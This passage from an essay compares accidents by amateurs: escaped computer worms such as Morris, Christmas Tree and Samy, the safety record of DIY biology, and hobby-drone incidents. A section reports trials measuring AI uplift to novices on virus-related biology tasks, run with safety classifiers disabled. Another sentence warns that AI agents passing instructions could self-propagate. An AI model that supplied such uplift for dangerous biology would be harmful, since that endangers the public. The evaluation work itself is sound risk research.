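When Morris saw how fast the worm was spreading, he called Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 a.m. Sudduth posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list, with three short instructions for stopping the worm. The warning included an apology, which Donn Seeley of the University of Utah quotes in *A Tour of the Worm*: "Here is the gist of a message I got: I'm sorry."

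Hardly anyone saw the message in time. Spafford put the delay at well over 24 hours and blamed overloaded machines and networks. eWeek put it at about two days and said an administrator had shut down a gateway between networks to keep the worm from getting through. Both explanations may be right. Many sites had also disconnected themselves, which protected them but cut them off from advice. Defenders' warnings were delayed too, and one that Spafford sent at 8:18 that morning reached the University of Maryland at nine in the evening.

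Sudduth's warning would have been late even if it had been delivered promptly. Peter Yee at Berkeley had warned the same mailing list almost an hour earlier, and by then the worm had already spread across the country. Cornell's commission concluded that Morris had made only minimal efforts to halt the worm and had told nobody in a position of responsibility. He could have telephoned one of the affected universities without relying on the network he had just clogged. But it isn't obvious whom he should have called, since GAO found that users who discovered the worm did not know where to report it.

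Recovery took about two days at most sites. Berkeley's programmers published initial steps to halt the spread by 5 a.m. on Thursday, November 3, and posted repairs for the flaws late that night. By Friday evening most sites had got rid of the worm. Some institutions wiped their systems, and some stayed off the network for as long as a week, according to the FBI. GAO heard that a number of sites had still not reconnected almost a month later. Stray copies were still trying to infect machines in early December.

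### Counting the machines and the cost

GAO traced the usual figure of 6,000 infected computers, or a tenth of the Internet, to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of MIT's machines. Somebody then applied that rate to the whole network. The worm could infect only two makes of computer, and sites had different mixtures of machines, so MIT's rate did not necessarily hold elsewhere. At the University of Pennsylvania, the worm tried 210 times in 12 hours to infect machines and failed each time.

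A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the Internet estimated that the Morris worm had affected between 1,000 and 3,000 machines. Spafford thought it had affected less than 5% of machines, which would be under 3,000. *The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003) put the share at 5% or more, which would be at least 3,000. Cornell's commission could not confirm the figure of 6,000 and said only that the total was surely in the thousands. No organization was responsible for counting, so a more exact figure probably isn't available.

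The cost is even less certain. The same Harvard researcher estimated total losses at between $100,000 and $10 million. The lower figure seems too low, because two laboratories alone estimated their losses at a combined $172,500. NASA's Ames Research Center reported $72,500 and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory $100,000, both mainly in staff time. The Second Circuit reported costs per site from $200 to more than $53,000.

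At the other extreme, a computer security industry association estimated the damage at about $96 million. With 6,000 infected machines, that would be $16,000 each, though the worm destroyed no files. Cornell's commission called the estimate "grossly exaggerated" and "self-serving", and the association's members did stand to gain from alarm about security.

If the worm's true cost was between $172,500 and $10 million, it did roughly 3 to 200 times as much damage as the $50,000 accident in the invented table. A student's experiment could therefore be expensive, but this one cost far less than the $5 billion catastrophe that would make tinkerers as dangerous as attackers in that example.

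The total was also low because Morris did not write the worm to destroy or alter data. Computer experts told GAO that a slightly different program could have erased files on every machine it reached, or quietly altered information for weeks. This is some evidence against the view that intent doesn't matter. Because Morris did not want to destroy anything, each infected site lost a couple of days' work but kept its data. His harmless aim did not slow the worm, however, and administrators had to treat it as hostile until they had analyzed it.

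### Other experiments that got loose

Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto research center had run into a similar problem years earlier and had fared much better. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes programs that split large calculations among idle computers, mostly at night. The center had over 100 suitable machines. One evening the researchers left a small worm running as a test, and the next morning they found that dozens of computers had crashed. Whenever someone restarted a machine, the worm took it over and crashed it again.

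The researchers suspected that one copy had become corrupted as it moved, so it could not start properly on a new machine and kept looking for others. Some of the machines were behind locked doors, but an "ill-formed but very real concern" about such an event had led the researchers to build in an emergency stop. They sent a special message across the network that stopped every copy, leaving 100 dead machines around the building.

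Shoch and Hupp had also kept the worm off people's disks by leaving out the software it needed to use them. Afterwards they added a separate program that monitored worms and could shut down any that grew beyond set limits. Their later worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month. The Xerox researchers' mistake was at least as puzzling as Morris's, but it led only to a morning of restarting computers. They had their colleagues' cooperation, a network inside one company and a way to stop the worm.

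A student in West Germany wrote the Christmas Tree program of December 1987 to draw a Christmas tree on the screen, and he sent it to some friends, according to Network World's *Christmas in March?* (1999). The program spread only when a recipient ran it. It then drew the tree and mailed itself to everyone on that person's electronic address lists. According to Cluley's *A short history of Christmas malware*, the student reportedly said that he only wanted to send greetings to his friends. That doesn't fully explain why he made the program mail itself to their contacts. He must have wanted the greeting to spread, but he may not have thought about how far it would go.

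Such a program spreads to more and more people whenever each person who runs it causes more than one other person to run it. Suppose everyone has 50 contacts and only one in ten opens the greeting. Each round is then five times as large as the last, and more than 15,000 people run the program in the sixth round alone. Some addresses were mailing lists, which made the spread worse. The program had no limit on the number of rounds.

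The CHRISTMA EXEC worm passed from a university network into IBM's internal mail system. An IBM spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times, in *Does Your Computer Have a Virus?*, that it had reached major IBM installations across the United States and slowed mail delivery, but that staff had trapped it the same day. She called it "an inconvenience, really". IBM researchers Capek, Chess and colleagues (2003) were blunter in *Merry christma*, writing that it "clogged up networks worldwide". IBM had an obvious reason to play down the incident in 1987, but neither account describes any lost data. Ducklin (2022), in *The CHRISTMA EXEC network worm*, also attributes the harm to the bandwidth the worm used.

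The number of computers a worm reaches is not enough to judge its harm. Someone at a Swiss university released the Father Christmas worm three days before Christmas 1988, and about 6,000 computers received it. Green and Sisson (1989) found in *The "Father Christmas Worm"* that only a small percentage of them ran it. The press happened to give the same number for the Morris worm, which caused far more disruption.

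In August 2003 an unknown author tried to use a worm to do good. A worm called Blaster was infecting Windows computers, and the new one, Welchia, entered through the same flaw, removed Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's repair. We infer the author's motive from this behavior, but it is hard to see what else the program was for. Welchia searched for machines to fix so vigorously that its traffic clogged networks, including the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet, and disrupted check-in at Air Canada. It was set to delete itself at the start of 2004, but that was more than four months away, and preventing harm in the first week would have required a limit on its speed.

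In October 2005, 19-year-old Samy Kamkar released a worm on the social network MySpace to amuse himself and become more popular. When someone viewed an infected profile, the worm sent Kamkar a friend request from their account, added a line to their profile calling him their hero, and copied itself there to infect their visitors. He had expected it to grow slowly. Within about 20 hours he had over a million requests, and MySpace took the site offline to remove the worm. It had altered people's profiles without permission, but the main harm was the interruption to the site.

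Reaching a million people takes about 20 doublings, so Kamkar's worm doubled roughly once an hour on average. At a steady rate, it would have reached only about 1,000 people after ten hours, halfway through. Someone who checks such an experiment in the evening may see nothing alarming and find serious damage by morning. This is one reason an automatic limit is better protection than an author who plans to monitor the experiment.

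None of these people built a program to destroy data. At Xerox the copies crashed machines, and in the other cases they filled networks or forced an operator to shut something down. The damage depended mostly on how fast the copies multiplied and how soon someone could stop them.

### From pranks to profit and sabotage

There was plenty of malice at the start, so the history of worms is not simply one of innocent students giving way to criminals. The New York Times' *Computer Systems Under Siege* (1988) reported that almost all the known viruses then circulating in the United States were "overtly malicious". Unlike a worm, a virus attaches itself to another program and usually needs a person to pass it on. One virus found in Israel, apparently a political protest, would have made infected programs erase all stored files on May 13, 1988, but a student discovered and dismantled it.

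A virus at Lehigh University in 1987 copied itself to four disks and then destroyed the computer's file system. GAO reported that it infected several hundred computers, many of which lost all their data. Another virus destroyed nearly 40% of patients' records at an American medical center and a nearby university, according to the Los Angeles Times. These viruses spread mainly on floppy disks, so they reached fewer machines than the Morris worm, but they did much more damage to each one. The newspaper also reported that organizations tended to keep quiet about outbreaks, so nobody had a reliable count of outbreaks of either kind.

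Worm writers later had more to gain. By the early 2000s criminals were using infected computers to send junk mail, and they went on to rent out large groups of them. A criminal who does this wants the machines to keep working and their owners to notice nothing, so a successful attack can be less noticeable than Morris's failed experiment. Criminals who use ransomware, by contrast, make money from disruption by locking a victim's files and demanding payment.

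Governments also began to write or sponsor worms. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. In May 2017 WannaCry locked files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. NotPetya, which followed a month later, looked like ransomware but destroyed data with no practical way to recover it. Western governments blamed Russia's military.

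The White House estimated NotPetya's damage at more than $10 billion. That is a thousand times the Harvard researcher's highest figure for the Morris worm, before allowing for inflation. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of motive, because far more businesses depended on networks by 2017. But NotPetya combined traits that had been separate in the early cases. It spread rapidly by itself, as the Morris worm did, and it wrecked the machines it reached, as the Lehigh virus did.

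Attackers also lose control of their programs. NotPetya began in Ukraine, then spread to multinational companies and even to businesses in Russia. Stuxnet infected computers well beyond its target. States as well as students have failed to contain their worms, so a worm's escape isn't evidence that its author was only curious.

### Fragile networks, then and now

The early networks were unusually fragile, which is a good reason to doubt how much we can learn from these accidents. A Berkeley researcher estimated that three-quarters of the Internet's computers ran some version of Unix, so many computers often shared the same flaw. Machines trusted each other, and some sites told Spafford that the worm had quickly guessed more than half their passwords. There was no emergency team until the Defense Department set one up later that November. Denning (1989) warned that an attack on an open network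 showed little about closed networks used for critical operations.

By 2001 some security experts thought the Internet had become too varied for another worm to do what the Morris worm had done. Keith Bostic, who had fought that worm, disagreed. He told eWeek that the growing number of Windows machines could make the network more uniform, with "lots and lots of vulnerabilities". Two years later, the Blaster and Welchia worms spread among Windows machines.

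Those later outbreaks also showed that the Internet of 1988 was not unique in being easy to break into. They exposed a weakness that GAO had described in 1989. Manufacturers were slow to send out repairs, and busy or inexpert administrators did not always install them. About a month before Blaster and Welchia appeared, Microsoft had released a repair for the flaw they used. It had also released the repair that would have stopped WannaCry from spreading about two months before that outbreak.

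The Internet's openness helped people fight the worm as well as helping it spread. Spafford credited easy communication and sharing of software with letting people across the country work out a cure together. But no one could stop the worm everywhere at once. IBM could trap the Christmas Tree program on its own network within a day, and MySpace could switch off its own site. A tinkerer's accident on a platform with one operator may reach a million people and still be over by the next evening, but if it crosses many owners' systems, each of them has to act before it ends.

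The share of the 1988 Internet that the Morris worm infected, whether it was 2% or 10%, can't be applied to today's Internet. But a program can repeat the pattern if it has a way to copy itself, targets that share the same software, and no working limit on its copying. AI agents that pass instructions to each other could meet all three conditions. Outages can also do more harm now. In 1988 the victims were mostly researchers, who lost computing time and a few nights' sleep. In 2017 the WannaCry worm forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

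## Amateur biology: whether easier access made amateurs dangerous

The Morris worm surprised most of its victims, but people warned about the risks of amateur biology in advance, so we can compare their predictions with about twenty years of experience.

### Garages, bars and community laboratories

In 2005 Rob Carlson described in *Wired* building a laboratory in his garage with equipment he bought online. He was hardly an amateur, since he had worked closely with the first synthetic biologists, who treat living things as something to engineer. In 2008 Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell started a message board, DIYbio.org, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and used it to announce evenings in local bars, where small groups did simple experiments such as extracting DNA from strawberries.

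The costs then fell quickly, as Grushkin and colleagues explain in a 2013 Wilson Center report. After the 2008 recession, shrinking biotech companies sold used equipment on eBay, and reading and writing DNA became cheap enough for hobbyists. People who had worked in kitchens and garages began to pool their money for "community laboratories", first in Brooklyn and then in Sunnyvale, California. By 2013 there were at least 14 in Europe and North America.

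Brookings' *Do-It-Yourself Biology Shows Safety Risks of an Open Innovation Movement* later put the American movement at more than 50 spaces and nearly 30,000 people, but that figure includes "followers" as well as people who do experiments. Growth has not been steady. For *Make your own laboratory*, Eireiner (2025) interviewed 23 practitioners in Britain, Germany and Canada. She reports that a Montreal group closed its laboratory in 2022 and that British groups lost members after the pandemic began.

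As early as 2009, *The Wall Street Journal* asked, "Are biohackers a threat to national security?" In 2012 *The New York Times* suggested that amateurs might use published research on a mutant bird flu to start an epidemic. At a conference in Cambridge, England, in 2013, a delegate warned of "thousands of people making millions of invasive species". Meanwhile, one reaction to the movement quoted in *Nature Biotechnology* was "This is a joke, right?", and some professionals doubted that amateurs could do anything at all.

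### The 2013 survey and the people it could miss

To replace this speculation with data, Grushkin and colleagues ran a 26-question online survey from January to March 2013. They invited people through DIYbio.org, the forums of shared workshops, and community leaders. They received 359 replies, which they estimated represented 8% to 12% of all practitioners.

Most respondents worked around other people. The survey allowed them to name more than one workplace. 46% named a community laboratory, 35% a hackerspace (a shared workshop, usually for electronics), 28% an academic, corporate or government laboratory, and 26% their home. Only 8% worked exclusively at home. Many were well educated, and 19% had a doctorate.

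The amateurs' experiments were modest. In the previous two years, 45% had added a gene to bacteria and 13% had synthesized a gene. Grushkin and colleagues compare this to a computer club in which few members have ever written a program and fewer than half have installed one. Nearly all the work was at Biosafety Level 1, the lowest American safety level, which covers organisms that don't normally cause disease. Of the 210 people who answered the relevant question, 12 had worked at Level 2, which covers moderate hazards. Most of those 12 had used human cells that don't cause disease on their own.

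This is good evidence about the typical amateur of 2013, who could not have started an epidemic, but weaker evidence about unusual ones. The invitations went out through places where sociable amateurs gather, so loners were less likely to see them. If 20% of amateurs worked only at home but were a third as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up about 8% of the replies, the figure the survey reported. A small sample can also miss rare behavior. If one amateur in 1,000 was doing something dangerous, a random sample of 359 would include none of them about 70% of the time.

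The survey team was also close to the people it studied. Grushkin, who designed the questions, co-founded the Brooklyn laboratory Genspace, according to *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science* (Wexler, Choi and colleagues, 2023). Bobe of DIYbio.org had a say in the questions, and the report recommended that governments fund community laboratories. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the team published its raw data and acknowledged that nobody can know what every member of such a movement is doing.

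Later work supports their picture of educated practitioners but has the same limitation. Eireiner cites a 2021 community survey in which 76% of respondents had or were studying for a degree in the natural sciences, but she warns that home workers may be underrepresented among her own interviewees. Jefferson and colleagues add that the people doing the more sophisticated experiments tended to be trained biologists. Brookings, by contrast, worried that most DIY biologists had little or no formal training. Both could be true if most people doing experiments are graduates and most of the much larger group who only follow the field are not. In that case, "amateur" often refers to someone with scientific training who works outside a professional lab.

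### Recorded harms and near misses

The best-known incidents involve people who experimented on themselves. In October 2017 Josiah Zayner, a biophysicist whose company sells gene-editing kits to amateurs, injected himself with a home-made gene-editing treatment during a conference talk in San Francisco. A few months later he said publicly that he regretted it. In 2020 a group called RaDVaC published instructions for a home-made COVID-19 vaccine that people could give themselves. *Pirate Talk*, a paper on interviewing such experimenters, mentions infection at the injection site as one of the risks. Zettler, Guerrini and Sherkow (2019) worried more that patients might give up effective treatments in the hope of cheaper, unproven genetic ones.

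Self-experimenters mainly endanger themselves, so they are poor examples of amateurs who might start an epidemic. They can endanger strangers by publishing the recipe or selling the product, because the people who try it may understand the risks less well.

A company can also expose careful amateurs to harmful bacteria. In 2017 German authorities warned that they had found disease-causing bacteria in a mail-order gene-editing kit from the United States that should have contained only a harmless laboratory strain. A buyer who followed every instruction would still have handled the contaminants without knowing it. More care by hobbyists does little to prevent this kind of accident, so somebody has to test the kits. A contaminated batch reaches all its buyers at about the same time.

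Releases into the environment have so far caused more worry than harm. In June 2013 a California group raised almost $500,000 to make a glow-in-the-dark plant and promised seeds to more than 6,000 backers. Because of the method the group chose, American rules did not cover the seeds, so backers could have planted them anywhere in the country. The group gave up in 2017 without delivering any seeds, because of technical failure rather than any safeguard.

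Grushkin and colleagues also found that about 38% of respondents worked in more than one place, and that some carried parts of their experiments between laboratories, risking spills on the way. Eight of 212 respondents took their waste to university laboratories, perhaps without permission. These habits matter little with harmless organisms, but they would be a serious concern if the same people moved on to riskier ones.

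### Salmonella in teaching laboratories

For comparison, students in supervised laboratories have caused several outbreaks. In December 2010 New Mexico's health department identified three people with the same strain of *Salmonella*. One was a student and the other two were children of students. The students were taking microbiology courses at two community college campuses. In *2011 Salmonella Outbreak Associated with Lab Exposure*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 109 people who fell ill between August 2010 and June 2011. According to Food Safety News' *Salmonella Linked to Labs Infected 109*, they lived in 38 states, 13 went to hospital and one died. Among the ill, 60% had been in or near a microbiology laboratory in the week before they fell ill, compared with 2% of a control group.

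CDC's *Human Salmonella Typhimurium Infections Linked to Microbiology Laboratories* (2014) reports another outbreak, with 41 illnesses since November 2013, though the headline of Food Safety News' *CDC Reports 42 Salmonella Typhimurium Illnesses Linked to Labs* (2014) gives one more. Of those who fell ill, 62% were 21 or younger and 36% went to hospital. In 2017 another 24 people fell ill in 16 states, and six went to hospital, according to CDC's *Notification of Multistate Outbreak of Salmonella Typhimurium Infections* (2017). Nobody died in either of these later outbreaks.

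| Outbreak | People ill | In hospital | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 109 | 13 | 1 |
| 2013–14 | 41 or 42 | 36% | 0 |
| 2017 | 24 | 6 | 0 |

At least 174 people fell ill in outbreaks linked to clinical and teaching laboratories, which had instructors or professional staff. Amateur biology has no documented outbreak of comparable size. Far more people pass through college laboratories each year, and nobody has calculated a rate of illness for either group, so the difference doesn't show that amateurs are more careful than students. More likely, the students were handling a microbe that causes disease and the amateurs mostly weren't. CDC accordingly advised laboratories to use harmless or weakened strains where possible.

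barfblog's *24 sick in 16 states* recounts that laboratory professionals wrote safety guidelines for teaching after the 2011 outbreak. Each later outbreak was smaller than the one before, so the guidelines may have helped. But they did not stop the outbreaks, and the 2017 strain was closely related to the earlier ones. Written advice seems to be a weaker safeguard than not giving beginners a dangerous organism.

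### The community's own safeguards

DIY biologists began with written codes, drafting two similar ones at workshops of European and American delegates in 2011. The entire safety guidance in each was "Adopt safe practices". The European code also included a line on modesty, "Know you don't know everything". That is better advice for a tinkerer than most safety rules, but it is just as hard to enforce.

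Shared laboratories have more practical controls. In most, the directors approve what members buy, bring in and take away. Jefferson and colleagues report that BioCurious, the Sunnyvale laboratory, gives a safety orientation to everyone who works at the bench, whatever their education, and that a committee reviews requests to use organisms that aren't on an approved list. BioCurious's code, reproduced in *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation*, bans injecting substances into people and requires genetically modified material to stay in the laboratory that made it. Most community laboratories allow only Level 1 work, but at least one, in Berkeley, allows Level 2.

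These rules work partly because other people are present. A director can look at the project itself, which an identity check for an AI tool doesn't cover, and someone at the next bench can point out a mistake before it causes an accident. People who work only at home don't have this protection.

In January 2013 DIYbio.org launched a free service that let amateurs ask biosafety professionals questions. The FBI also brought amateurs and its own agents together at conferences in 2011 and 2012, so that lab members would know whom to call about a suspicious visitor and agents would recognize a false alarm. Grushkin and colleagues admit that these measures may not stop a determined attacker. The question service was probably more useful for preventing accidents, because it gave curious people somewhere to ask for advice.

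The best evidence on whether these safeguards change behavior comes from the pandemic. In early 2020 hundreds of volunteers joined Just One Giant Lab, an online open-science platform, to work on tests, masks and treatments for COVID-19. Wexler and colleagues read about 1,300 pages of its discussions and other material and interviewed 31 participants. Some volunteers had proposed going out to collect samples until others objected. Doing so could have brought the virus into their laboratories. One interviewee described the danger as "not necessarily evil doers, but incompetent doers".

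Within about a month the platform had a ten-member safety board and fifteen pages of guidelines. The board chose to advise on projects rather than approve or ban them. Some members thought volunteers would not accept its authority, and others feared being liable if a project they approved hurt somebody.

Wexler and colleagues later asked 12 project participants about the guidelines. Nine knew of them, and eight of those nine had received one of the platform's small grants, which required applicants to tick a box saying they had read the guidelines and would follow them. The three who did not know of them had received no grant. The tick-box seems to have raised awareness with little effort, but none of the 12 mentioned using the guidelines. Many projects never got far enough to need them, and interviewees thought the leaders of the few advanced ones already knew how to work safely.

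The platform also turned down RaDVaC when the vaccine group asked about joining. Two interviewees credited the norms the board had set, although there was no formal review. RaDVaC had already published its instructions on its website, so the refusal protected the platform's reputation more than the public. As with the unilateralist's curse, cautious groups could not stop a more confident one from going ahead elsewhere.

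No study has compared accident rates with and without these safeguards. They plausibly reduce accidents where a laboratory controls what people can handle, but their effect is unproven where they rely on people reading something. *DIY Biology*, an essay from a fellowship project, argues more broadly that biosafety frameworks don't suit the variety of people and places now involved because they were designed for formal laboratories.

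### Trials of AI help for beginners

In theory, AI models can now supply much of the skill amateurs lacked in 2013. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Novices with AI did better than those with only the internet, and also outperformed experts. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), the study had 57 novices, and AI made them about four times as accurate.

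Until recently, trials of AI help with laboratory work were tiny. The same comparison lists one with eight people, which found no evidence that AI helped, and one with ten, in which the AI group did somewhat better but the sample was too small for the result to mean much.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger trial. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that modeled the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, so refusals from those classifiers don't explain the result.

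Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

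AI may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results do make a very large effect unlikely. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching someone do them.

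One of the trial's organizers wrote in a post for the research group METR (2026) that the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions, and that several lowered their estimates of the risk. The organizer also warned that participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well, and called for new trials about twice a year. Four new frontier models came out during this trial.

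A reanalysis has since weakened the idea that beginners failed mainly because of poor lab technique. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the hardest tasks. The original coding suggested that 56 people had asked for the right materials, yet only 12 finished, so about four in five seemed to have failed during the lab work. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 successes out of 29 is 41%. Those 29 may have been more able to begin with, but many of the others had the wrong plan before they started the lab work.

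Bad advice from the models was part of the reason, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They expect that later trials could find more benefit. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and call lack of laboratory experience a weak barrier to deliberate misuse. However, AI still seems to help less with lab experiments than with other scientific work. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found this among professional researchers.

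These trials all measured success, but a tinkerer can have an accident without succeeding. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people with AI started more tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, though they finished no more often. At home with hazardous material, that could be especially dangerous, because more people would be partway through something they don't fully understand. The trial doesn't show whether this would happen at home, since everyone had safety training and a proper laboratory.

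Amateurs can also use AI in biology without handling any samples. One project on Just One Giant Lab was an app that would use machine learning to compare a normal cough with the cough of someone with COVID-19. A wrong answer could have reassured a sick person, but nobody needed a sample of the virus to build the app.

### How much a clean record can prove

Amateur biology has gone about twenty years without a known disaster. That is long enough to rule out frequent disasters, but not rare ones.

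Suppose that disasters happen at random at a constant average rate of *r* per year. The chance of seeing none in *t* years is

e^(−*rt*)

| True average rate | Chance of 20 years without a disaster |
|---|---|
| Once in 5 years | 2% |
| Once in 10 years | 14% |
| Once in 50 years | 67% |
| Once in 100 years | 82% |
| Once in 500 years | 96% |

Twenty years without a disaster are enough to rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a rate higher than about one every seven years. That discredits the forecasts made from 2008 to 2012 that something terrible would happen within a few years. Someone who initially thought rates of "once in 5 years" and "once in 100 years" were equally likely should now be about 98% sure of the second.

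The record is much weaker evidence on whether the rate is once in 50 years or once in 500. Someone who started out evenly split between the two should still give once in 50 years a probability of about 41%. The difference matters because the higher rate means ten times the expected harm. In the earlier invented example, a once-in-50-years accident accounted for most of the harm that tinkerers did.

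The calculation also treats all twenty years alike, which makes the record look more reassuring than it is. In the early years there were few amateurs, and they were doing things like extracting DNA from strawberries. If only the last ten years involved work that could have gone badly wrong, the record rules out only disasters more frequent than about one in three years. It also provides almost no evidence about work that amateurs haven't yet tried. If AI led to ten times as many attempts at risky experiments, a once-in-500-years disaster would become a once-in-50-years one, and nobody could detect that change from the earlier record.

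Small accidents would be more informative than disasters because there should be many more of them, but they are also easier to miss. Health officials found the *Salmonella* outbreaks because sick people saw doctors and public laboratories compared the DNA of the bacteria. Someone who gets a mild infection after experimenting in a garage may never connect the two, and has no employer or college to report it to.

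## Hobby drones: whether rules and built-in limits work

Small accidents in garage laboratories mostly go unrecorded, but drones fly where pilots, police and sensors can detect them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, estimates that Americans operate more than a million drones. Many of their pilots have no aviation training. The FAA has tried registration, a knowledge test, broadcast identification and fines. The Chinese company DJI, the dominant manufacturer, added geofencing, software that stops a drone or warns its pilot near restricted airspace. In 2024 and 2025 DJI removed the part that stopped drones and kept the warnings, so we can check whether stopping them had made a difference.

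### Sightings, near misses and collisions

The FAA receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, according to its *Drone Sightings Near Airports*. Quarterly figures from The Debrief and from Magill's *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (2026) add up to 1,864 reports for 2025, or about 155 a month. *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope* (Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues, 2019) gives an average of 147 a month for 2016. Reports rose and fell in between, but in 2025 they were roughly at their 2016 level.

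Over a decade, airline crews and others reported 240 near midair collisions at the 30 busiest US airports, and 122 of them involved drones, according to the Associated Press' *Drones pose increasing risk to airliners near major US airports*. Reporting is voluntary, so the count leaves out some incidents.

Confirmed collisions are much rarer. In September 2017 a hobbyist's drone hit an Army helicopter near Staten Island, New York. He was flying it out of sight and learned of the collision only when investigators contacted him. In January 2025 a drone became entangled with a paraglider, and the pilot had to make an emergency landing. Two days later another drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. The FAA's sighting reports don't include a running total of confirmed collisions, so this list may be incomplete.

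Even a large number of drone sightings can prove little, as the closure of London's Gatwick Airport showed. On the evening of December 19, 2018, staff reported a drone near the runway, and further reports kept the airport closed for most of the next day and a half. The closure disrupted about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. Police collected more than 100 reports from witnesses they considered credible, but nobody produced an authenticated photograph or video. Police also flew their own drones during the search, and the chief constable admitted that some witnesses might have seen those. Police arrested a local couple, released them without charge and later paid them £200,000 in damages and costs. The investigation ended in 2019 without a suspect.

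There may have been a drone at Gatwick. But once everyone at an airport is looking for a drone, people can easily mistake a distant light or a bird for one, so 100 reports are not independent pieces of evidence.

Trained pilots also make mistakes when reporting drones. In April 2026 an airliner crew approaching San Diego reported hitting a drone at 3,000 feet, and in June a crew approaching New York's Kennedy airport also reported hitting one. Neither case produced any physical evidence of a collision. sUAS News' *Airprox Reality Check* (2025), an open letter to the UK Airprox Board, which assesses near misses, discusses a reported drone that turned out to be F-15 fighter jets. Its writer, who defends drone pilots, asks the board to reconsider more than 800 earlier reports. In another case, a Boeing 787 pilot near Heathrow reported a yellow and black drone about 30 metres away. The airport's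 drone detection unit had reported nothing, but the board still concluded that the object "could have been a drone".

Height is another reason to doubt some drone sightings. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a university study funded by the FAA, used sensors to record the altitude of 6,037 drone flights. Only 138, or 2.3%, went above 1,200 feet. An object seen at 3,000 feet may be an unusually high-flying drone, but a balloon, a bird or another aircraft is at least as plausible.

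Sighting reports also miss most drone flights. ASSURE's sensors detected about 1,120 flights in the controlled airspace around three airports in Indiana and Florida, mostly during 2024. In the first nine months of that year, people reported only five sightings near those airports, and the places with the most reports did not match the places with the most flights. A change in the number of sightings may therefore reflect how closely people are watching more than how pilots behave.

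### The drone that hit a firefighting aircraft

On January 9, 2025, while wildfires burned in Los Angeles, computer game developer Peter Akemann launched a small DJI drone from the top floor of a parking structure in Santa Monica. His lawyer later said in court that he wanted to see whether a friend's house had survived. Akemann described his motive as part curiosity and part concern, according to AVBrief's *Drone Operator in Super Scooper Collision Jailed*.

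The FAA had temporarily banned drones from the area. Akemann flew his at least 2,500 metres towards the fire and lost sight of the drone, according to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025). The drone then hit a Super Scooper, an aircraft that scoops up water and drops it on fires, and made a hole about three by six inches in the plane's left wing. The two crew members landed safely, but the collision temporarily halted all firefighting flights over the Palisades Fire, as FLYING's *Pilot of Drone That Grounded Blaze-Battling ‘Super Scooper’ Pleads Guilty* reported.

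The aircraft was out of service for four days, according to Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025), though other accounts give five days or a week. Repairs cost at least $65,169. A judge ordered Akemann to pay a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution, which also covered the rent Los Angeles County had paid for the grounded aircraft. The judge, who said he had to deter others, sentenced Akemann to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention. Prosecutors had asked for 30 days in prison, and the defence had asked for none.

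Akemann had a doctorate in mathematics, so he could presumably have understood the danger. But his lawyer said Akemann did not know he had hit an aircraft and assumed the drone had flown into a tree. Prosecutors pointed out that he did not admit the drone was his until after the FBI searched his home. If his lawyer was right, he had no sign from the flight itself that he had done any harm.

The payments came to about three times the $50,000 assigned to an accident in the invented table. It was mostly luck that nobody died. The head of Quebec's air service, which supplied the aircraft, said that a strike on an engine or the windshield could have killed the crew and people on the ground.

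Akemann was one of many people flying drones there. After the collision, the FBI and local agencies set up a team with equipment that could locate a drone and its pilot as soon as the drone was switched on. In one day, the team made 49 detections and intercepts, according to Avitt. The Forest Service recorded 184 drone incursions at the Palisades and Eaton fires, compared with a national total of 125 over seven years. The Los Angeles fires were unusually close to millions of people, but the search was also unusually thorough, so earlier fires probably had many drones that nobody recorded.

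A single sighting can pause firefighting flights for up to 15 minutes. If all 184 incursions had caused full pauses that didn't overlap, aircraft would have lost 46 hours. The real figure was probably much lower, but even a short pause could matter when a fire is close to homes.

### Registration, tests and broadcast identification

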